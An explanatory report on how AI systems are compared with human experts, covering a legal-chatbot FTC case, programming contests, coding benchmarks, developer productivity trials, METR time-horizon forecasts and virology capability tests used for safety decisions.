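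The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* against DoNotPay, announced in September 2024, alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. The company employed no attorneys and hired none to check the quality of its documents, and its own staff had not tested most of the legal features. The service also skipped the fact-finding that a lawyer would do. When a user wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a "short phrase" about the incident, gave the same irrelevant reply to whatever else the user typed, and then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

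DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told Ars Technica that the complaint concerned services it had long since discontinued and a few hundred customers, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

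The order also bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product performs like a lawyer or any other professional without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must produce that evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. The order does not specify a benchmark, a number of lawyers or a required score. A bar exam result would poorly support a claim about demand letters, because it would not show whether the product asks the client for the right facts. In a suitable test, DoNotPay and practising lawyers would interview the same clients and write the letters, and other lawyers would grade them blind.

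The order binds only DoNotPay and does not prevent an AI product from competing with lawyers. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported the case but distinguished it from California's rules against practising law without a licence. Ferguson wrote that if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would probably not serve the public.

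## Coding: from contests and test suites to software work

Comparisons in law usually depend on human graders, but a computer can check a program in seconds. Programming contests also set new problems each time, so nobody can have memorised the answers, and they attract people who have trained for years. When an AI system enters a contest live, the comparison avoids most of the faults that weaken other claims that AI matches experts. It is harder to infer from contest results how well the system would do the work that software companies pay for.

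### Contests with new problems

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university teams. *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* (AINews, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 finals, while the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 for OpenAI, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) announced that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had also reached the gold-medal standard by solving ten problems.

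Both companies worked under the same five-hour limit as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI received the same PDF of problems and sent its programs to an official judge. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the models could run their code but had no internet access. But an ICPC team is three students sharing one computer, while a company can run many copies of a model at once. The result is therefore better evidence of what a whole AI system can do in five hours than of what one model can do at a student's pace.

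ICPC problems have exact answers, but AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also runs heuristic contests, in which contestants keep improving their scores on a problem with no known best solution, such as planning delivery routes. Its annual World Tour Finals admit only the top 12 programmers from the previous year. In the 2025 heuristic final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model, which came second. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts his margin at about 9.5% after ten hours. Everyone used identical hardware, according to Creative Collaboration's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025). The model led early but lost its lead, much as the AI agents in RE-Bench did when the time limit grew.

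The 2026 heuristic final ran over two days, giving the human finalists more time than the year before, but OpenAI's system won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

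OpenAI's system also won the algorithm final, where problems have exact solutions, by 8,300 points to 4,300. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the five problems at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, so the AI's score was perfect. The human runner-up must have solved both 900-point problems and one of the 2,500-point problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a little extra software that let it use more computing during the contest. After two hours, the system had failed several times at both of the hardest problems. OpenAI sponsored the event, but a sponsor can't make a wrong program pass the judge's tests.

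The Decoder does not give the cost of the computing that OpenAI used. Sakana AI, a smaller company, reported spending $1,300 on computing when its ALE-Agent won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. An earlier version had come 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

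These wins support the claim that AI systems are skilled at contest programming, as well as the narrower claim that they score well on particular tests. The systems now beat the world's best contest programmers across different formats and on new problems. But a contest problem comes fully specified, with a scoring rule, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards.

### What a contest rating rewards

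Before AI systems began winning contest finals, contest ratings were the usual way to compare them with human programmers. A rating summarises many contests in one number, and the way it is calculated can overrate an inconsistent contestant.

AtCoder first turns a contestant's rank in each contest into a *performance*, usually between 0 and 3,500, with a method similar to the Elo system in chess. In the standard Elo formula, a contestant of strength *X* loses to an opponent rated *R* with probability

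1/(1 + 10^((*X* − *R*)/400))

The sum of these probabilities over all opponents is the number of people expected to finish ahead. The performance is the value of *X* for which that sum equals the number who actually finished ahead.

The *rating* then combines performances from many contests in a way that rewards high ones and barely penalises low ones. In a simplified version with four results, the best counts eight times as much as the worst, the second-best four times and the third twice. Someone who performs at 2,000 every time gets a rating of 2,000. Someone with one result of 2,600 and three of 1,400 gets 2,040, despite an average of only 1,700. This design suits AtCoder, which wants people to enter contests without fear of a bad day and to try risky ideas. Those aims don't apply to a model that has to attempt a fixed list of problems.

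Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), in *ALE-Bench*, tested models on 40 past AtCoder heuristic contests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which had four hours per problem to improve its program, earned a rating of 2,104, in the top 11.8% of active users. Its average performance of 1,520 was only in the top 22.3%. People with similar ratings were much steadier:

| Share of problems with a performance of at least | o4-mini-high | People rated 2,050–2,150 |
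|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,600 | 32.5% | 56.2% |

On the second measure, the model performed like people rated between 1,600 and 1,700, who reached 1,600 on 33.9% of problems. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI by average performance.

Their own data show that the rating depends heavily on which problems are included. When they scored the same runs on a subset of ten problems, the model's average fell from 1,520 to 1,411, but its rating fell from 2,104 to 1,386, which is around the middle of the human range. The rating fell further because it is based on the model's best results, which the subset happened to leave out.

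The model had only four hours, even on contests that originally lasted one to two weeks. It averaged 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones, so lack of time may explain part of its unevenness. However, it wrote more than 100 programs per problem in those four hours, far more than a person could try. The model dates from April 2025 and its rank is obsolete, but the same caution applies to similar ratings that developers quote for newer models.

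### Beating an expert's program

Contestants at AtCoder are trying to win. Other coding benchmarks compare an AI with a program that an expert has finished, and the validity of that comparison depends largely on what the expert was trying to do.

In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) described a test in which each AI agent received a working scientific program and had up to 12 hours to improve it using development data. Hidden test cases then determined the agent's score. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the expert solution on 86 of the 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 tasks, so few of its wins were narrow. Each agent ran only once per task, so its consistency across runs is unknown, but with 100 tasks the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's win rate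 is about 78% to 91%.

The weak point is how the expert solutions were made. EconoTimes describes each as a task-specific reference, but doesn't say who wrote them, how long they took or whether the writers were aiming for the highest score. A scientist who needs a program to analyse one dataset normally stops when the results are good enough. An agent with 12 hours and an instruction to improve the program could beat that scientist's result without being the better programmer. The 86 wins would be extraordinary if the experts had also spent 12 hours competing on the same data.

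*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark from Berkeley, has a better-documented human baseline. It grades most of its tasks against code that computer scientists released with their papers. The benchmark's makers delete the code that implements a paper's main contribution, and the agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that works better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

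The papers' authors had good reason to make this code perform well, since their published claims depended on it. But they had to find the idea and the place for it, while the agent knows which component to replace and works on a system built around the missing piece. The papers are also public, so a model may have read about the idea in training, which would help it match the authors' code more than surpass it. On balance, 28 of 48 against these authors is more informative than 86 of 100 against experts whose circumstances are unknown.

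In particle physics, experts still outperform AI agents. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) asks agents to analyze experimental data and expresses their scores as a percentage of an expert's. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60%, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Opus 5.5 31%. Opus 5.5's best attempt at one analysis reached 89% of the expert's score, but its average on that analysis was 49%. The agents mainly struggled to build a good analysis reliably, which would be somewhat easier if they started from a working program, as in the 100 scientific tasks.

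People and AI seldom attempt the same software task under similar conditions. AppSci-Bench is an exception: both built business agents, and they roughly tied. Srivastava and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.81 between human and AI scores across the seven tasks, so in this small sample, tasks that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

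Most professional programmers spend their time changing existing software. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this work, collects reported problems from open-source projects along with the fixes the projects accepted. An agent sees the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. Epoch AI explains that a program then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass. It also runs tests that already passed before the fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything they cover.

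Nobody measured a human baseline for these tasks in the ordinary sense. The human score is in effect 100% because each task is built so that the accepted fix passes, but another programmer working from the same report might well fail. Some tests accept only one way of solving the problem, which makes AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that these tests were written to check a particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version, are flawed.

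By August 2026, the leading agents solved more than 85% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *SWE-bench Science* (Vaughan, 2026), so flawed tasks may make up a good part of the rest. The best agent solved 47.9% of SWE-bench Science, which uses scientific software. Vaughan attributes the lower score to the need to understand what the code means in its field.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept changes written by AI. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging means accepting it.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. LeadDev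 gives a range from half to two-thirds, depending on the model. Some changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the problem.

Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, to correct for how strict the maintainers were. For example, if maintainers approved 70% of those human changes and 35% of the AI's, the AI would be doing half as well as people, which is better than the raw 35% suggests. The finding that about half would be rejected already includes this correction.

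The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to current ones. METR also warns against reading it as a fixed limit on what the agents could do because, unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work in response to review comments. The study shows that the benchmark's score overstated how many finished, acceptable changes an agent would produce on its first try.

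Newer benchmarks are meant to cover what a maintainer would demand. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 projects and specified faults that would block a merge. The median request is 148 words long, but the engineers' median solution changes 471 lines, so the agent must work out a great deal itself. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, so they don't mean that two-thirds of the changes were ready to merge. The benchmark's makers also selected the final tasks for being difficult for current models.

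AI agents are also weak on long projects. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks where they keep building on their own code. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the 69 tasks. The repeated risk of failure is enough to produce such a gap, since an agent with a 56.8% chance of passing each step would finish about 18% of three-step tasks. But the steps are very large. In one, the reference solution is a PHP interpreter of about 37,000 lines, which few programmers could write alone in less than several months. Without human attempts, the low completion rate can't show that people would do better.

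### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR has also studied how AI affects developers' work on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

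The 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40% longer, according to Domenic, one of the participants. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, and it could be close to zero.

The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This is the trial's most useful finding, because it casts doubt on productivity figures based on programmers' own estimates. The slowdown was found among developers who knew their code extremely well, using models that are now far behind. The trial also doesn't test whether AI matches experts, since no AI worked alone. A model could be slower than these developers and still beat a newcomer to the project, who would first have to learn what they already knew.

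A second experiment began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it could not give a reliable estimate because more and more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the estimate from those who remain is too low. For example, if half of all developers save 40% of their time and refuse, and the other half save 5% and take part, the experiment will show a saving of 5% when the true average is 22.5%.

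In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) rightly rejects some readers' view that the follow-up proved an 18% productivity boost. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% across the sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. Both estimates are still affected by the problem of missing developers. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). METR's researchers have moved past the 19% slowdown, so it should no longer be cited as the effect of AI on programming.

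### AI-written code at the laboratories

Developers' refusal to work without AI fits what the leading laboratories report. AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). But about 88% of code changes there needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

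The two figures are compatible because one measures the share of code and the other the share of changes. If an engineer spends a morning finding the cause of a fault and then asks AI for a ten-line fix, AI has written all of the code but contributed little to the solution. The 88% figure treats a change the same way whether an engineer gave a single hint or rewrote half of it, so it doesn't measure how much human labour is left. It also lacks a human baseline. Engineers routinely steer one another's work, and if colleagues also contribute to most changes that a human engineer writes, the 88% is weaker evidence against AI than it appears.

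Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That figure reflects demand inside a company that makes the agents, and an outside firm paying full price might use far fewer.

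Opus 5.5's benchmark results contrast most sharply with Anthropic's own assessment of the model. Opus 5.5 beat 86 of 100 expert programs, but the *System Card* (September 2026) judges that it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and finds no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic's engineers are a more demanding standard than the average programmer, and the company is judging its own model, but its judgment is based on watching the model do the job.

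### Hiring and job forecasts

Executives have made larger claims about programmers than the trials support. In December 2024 Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said the company would hire no more software engineers in 2025 because AI had raised their productivity by more than 30%. Salesforce sells AI agents, and METR's trial a few months later showed how wrong such impressions can be. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. AI's share did rise, but more slowly than he predicted across the industry as a whole. His forecast was also only about the share of code AI would write, and Google DeepMind's figures show that this share can be high while people remain involved in most changes.

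Evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers kept growing. AI replacing beginners first would produce this pattern, but higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also have hit beginners hardest. AI is unlikely to have started the decline by doing junior developers' work, because the best model solved only about 2% of SWE-bench tasks when the benchmark appeared in October 2023, though employers who believed AI would soon do that work may already have stopped hiring beginners.

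## How expert comparisons enter AI forecasts and safety decisions

Forecasters use comparisons of AI with human experts to estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, and AI companies use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. An error in the human baseline can move a predicted date by a year or more, or leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. In his forecast about radiologists, Hinton reasoned directly from reading images to doing the whole job. Newer forecasts include their steps and numbers, so readers can work out how much an error would change the result.

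### From timed people to a trend

The most influential of these inputs is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, where length means how long the task takes people. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes people three seconds, while greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes them eight hours.

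The researchers then timed professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The professionals had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

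Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. A logistic curve then relates its chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the human time, *t*. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so with that β it would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and 36% of 220-minute tasks.

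The last step is to plot each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days).

The time horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, but people often misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% horizon also reflects average success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

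A 50% success rate is also less lenient than it sounds, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, which makes hard tasks look too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

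### When models outgrow the tasks

By early 2026, the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January she had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

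The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few very long tasks, and researchers more often had to guess how long those take humans. METR also needs tasks that a model fails about half the time to locate its 50% horizon, and few remain when the model solves nearly all of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

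That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The first result compares models with people, but the second is harder to interpret because many first proposals from human researchers are useless too.

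### Whose hours count

METR's professionals were new to each project, as a freelancer or new employee would be. To see how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

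The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose the people timed take *k* times as long as people who know the project. Measured in the insiders' hours, every task is shorter by a factor of *k*, and so is every model's horizon. If horizons double every *D* months, reaching a given length takes log₂(*k*) extra doublings, so the forecast date moves later by

*D* × log₂(*k*)

| How many times slower the people timed are (*k*) | Delay if horizons double every seven months | Delay if they double every four months |
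|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 18 | 29 months | 17 months |

Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. At four months per doubling, that would happen in spring 2027 if task length is measured in contractors' hours, and in early 2028 if it is measured in insiders' hours and insiders are five times as fast. The first date applies to a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, and the second to one asking whether AI could replace its experienced staff. Because growth is so fast, a fivefold error in the baseline shifts the date by only nine months.

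This calculation assumes that *k* is the same for every task. If knowing the project helps more on long tasks, the horizon in insiders' hours grows more slowly than the measured horizon. Suppose insiders are twice as fast on one-hour tasks and eight times as fast on 16-hour tasks. When the measured horizon doubles four times, from one hour to 16, the horizon in insiders' hours doubles only twice, from half an hour to two hours. Its doubling time is therefore twice as long, and the error in a forecast based on the measured horizon grows with every year the forecast covers.

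Newcomers might instead lose most of their time getting set up, and setup matters less on a long task. If the two figures were swapped, the insiders' horizon would grow from 7.5 minutes to eight hours. That is six doublings, so progress would be faster than measured.

Kwa and colleagues found signs of this second pattern in SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. Horizons based on the estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The choice of reference group may therefore have doubled the apparent speed of progress.

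ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that METR's own trend is more stable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks appear shorter than they should, and time horizons measured against a constant level of human skill would grow faster than the published figure.

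Human time can also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking about two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason not to read the early part of the trend as steady progress. It doesn't explain the recent growth from o3's 110 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is all above 30 minutes.

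### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. He estimates that METR's method would give the best models in September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, based on their scores on a general index of AI capability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). When he estimated horizons for the models the companies had measured, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

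Two effects could together explain the whole ratio of 33 even if METR's measurements are right. First, if the companies measured tasks by the time their own staff would need, the difference between contractors and insiders could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Second, some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% are, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, the 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon is a fifth of it, so these requests would cut the apparent 80% horizon by another factor of five.

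Naam's figures are still a better guide than METR's to what an employee can safely delegate today. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A constant *k* can't explain the slower growth, though one that rises with task length could. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle which trend forecasters should use.

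### How AI 2027 used a saturated benchmark

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI automating AI research within a few years. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI agents that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers.

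Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. One extended METR's time horizon trend, and the other started from RE-Bench, the set of research problems on which METR had compared agents with experts. They used five of its seven problems, on which the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, higher than about 95% of human attempts, and fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores so far. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

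They did not treat saturation as the arrival of a superhuman coder. They listed what RE-Bench leaves out and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to cross. Lifland's median estimates were:

- 18 months for handling much longer tasks
- 3 months for working in large, complex codebases
- 6 months for working without tests or other outside feedback
- 1.4 months for managing several connected projects
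- 1.7 months for specialising in a company's own work
- 6.9 months for becoming cheap and fast enough
- 5.5 months for anything they had overlooked

These gaps add up to about three and a half years, though the model then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. RE-Bench therefore set the starting point, but most of the estimated time after that came from judgment. Lifland's 80% interval for the first gap ran from two months to 12 years. He estimated six months for the third gap, while professional forecasters estimated 18. Listing the gaps was still an improvement on stopping at a benchmark win, because critics could dispute each estimate separately.

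### The revised dates

The authors have changed their forecasts several times and have also changed their milestones. AI counts as an "automated coder" if a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a "superhuman AI researcher", a later milestone, if a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table gives the median forecasts of Lifland and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. The 2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

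| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April 2026 change came partly from METR's data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgment alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. A threefold error in the human task times would shift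 the date by the same amount.

By August, the group considered this required horizon a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and set 20 as the level of an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

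Uplift also depends on a human baseline, which is how fast the same programmers would work without AI. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4, while METR's second trial with developers suggested between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. A starting uplift of 4 moves the date to about September 2027, and a starting uplift of 1.2 moves it to about May 2029. Programmers' own estimates have been badly wrong before, so the later dates deserve more weight than the staff survey alone would support.

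The November revision was the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

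This evidence comes from the work itself, so it is more relevant than a benchmark score. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress a month earlier. The new dates are a reason to prepare for very fast progress, but they depend heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company.

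### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many AI companies have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of dangerous ability. They often compare the model with human experts to judge whether it has reached one of those levels.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The test's makers reported in 2025 that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

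Those conditions favoured the human experts more than the conditions in many medical comparisons did, since the virologists could look things up and answered questions within their own fields. The result is good evidence that o3 knew more about troubleshooting virology experiments than most virologists could work out during a test. It is much weaker evidence that o3 could help an untrained person make a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The report gives results only for the questions without images. The other 172 of the 279 questions require images, so a score on the text questions isn't comparable with the virologists' average on the full test.

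Results of this kind informed Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The company said it had ruled out the need for these protections for every earlier model but could not clearly do so for this one. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

A knowledge test is a sensible way to screen models. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, provided the testers have prompted it well. Testers can therefore clear a model that scores low, but they need to give a high-scoring model a more realistic test before they can judge it.

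### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026 by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The researchers registered their plan in advance. They set out to measure what benchmarks leave out, including manual skill and whether a beginner can get expert advice out of a model and apply it.

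In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in the British trial of medical chatbots, people using a high-scoring model did not achieve similarly high results.

However, those percentages represent only four completions with AI and five without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

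Other results in the trial leaned towards a benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it didn't test trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

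### Acting on a weak comparison

A developer can reasonably add safeguards on evidence that would not support a published claim that its model matches experts. A reader of such a claim wants to know whether it is true, while the developer has to choose before anyone knows. Let *p* be the probability that the model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, *L* the expected harm if it would, *r* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. Safeguards are worth adding when

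*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If the harm would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, and they would prevent half of it, the safeguards are worth adding whenever *p* is above 2%.

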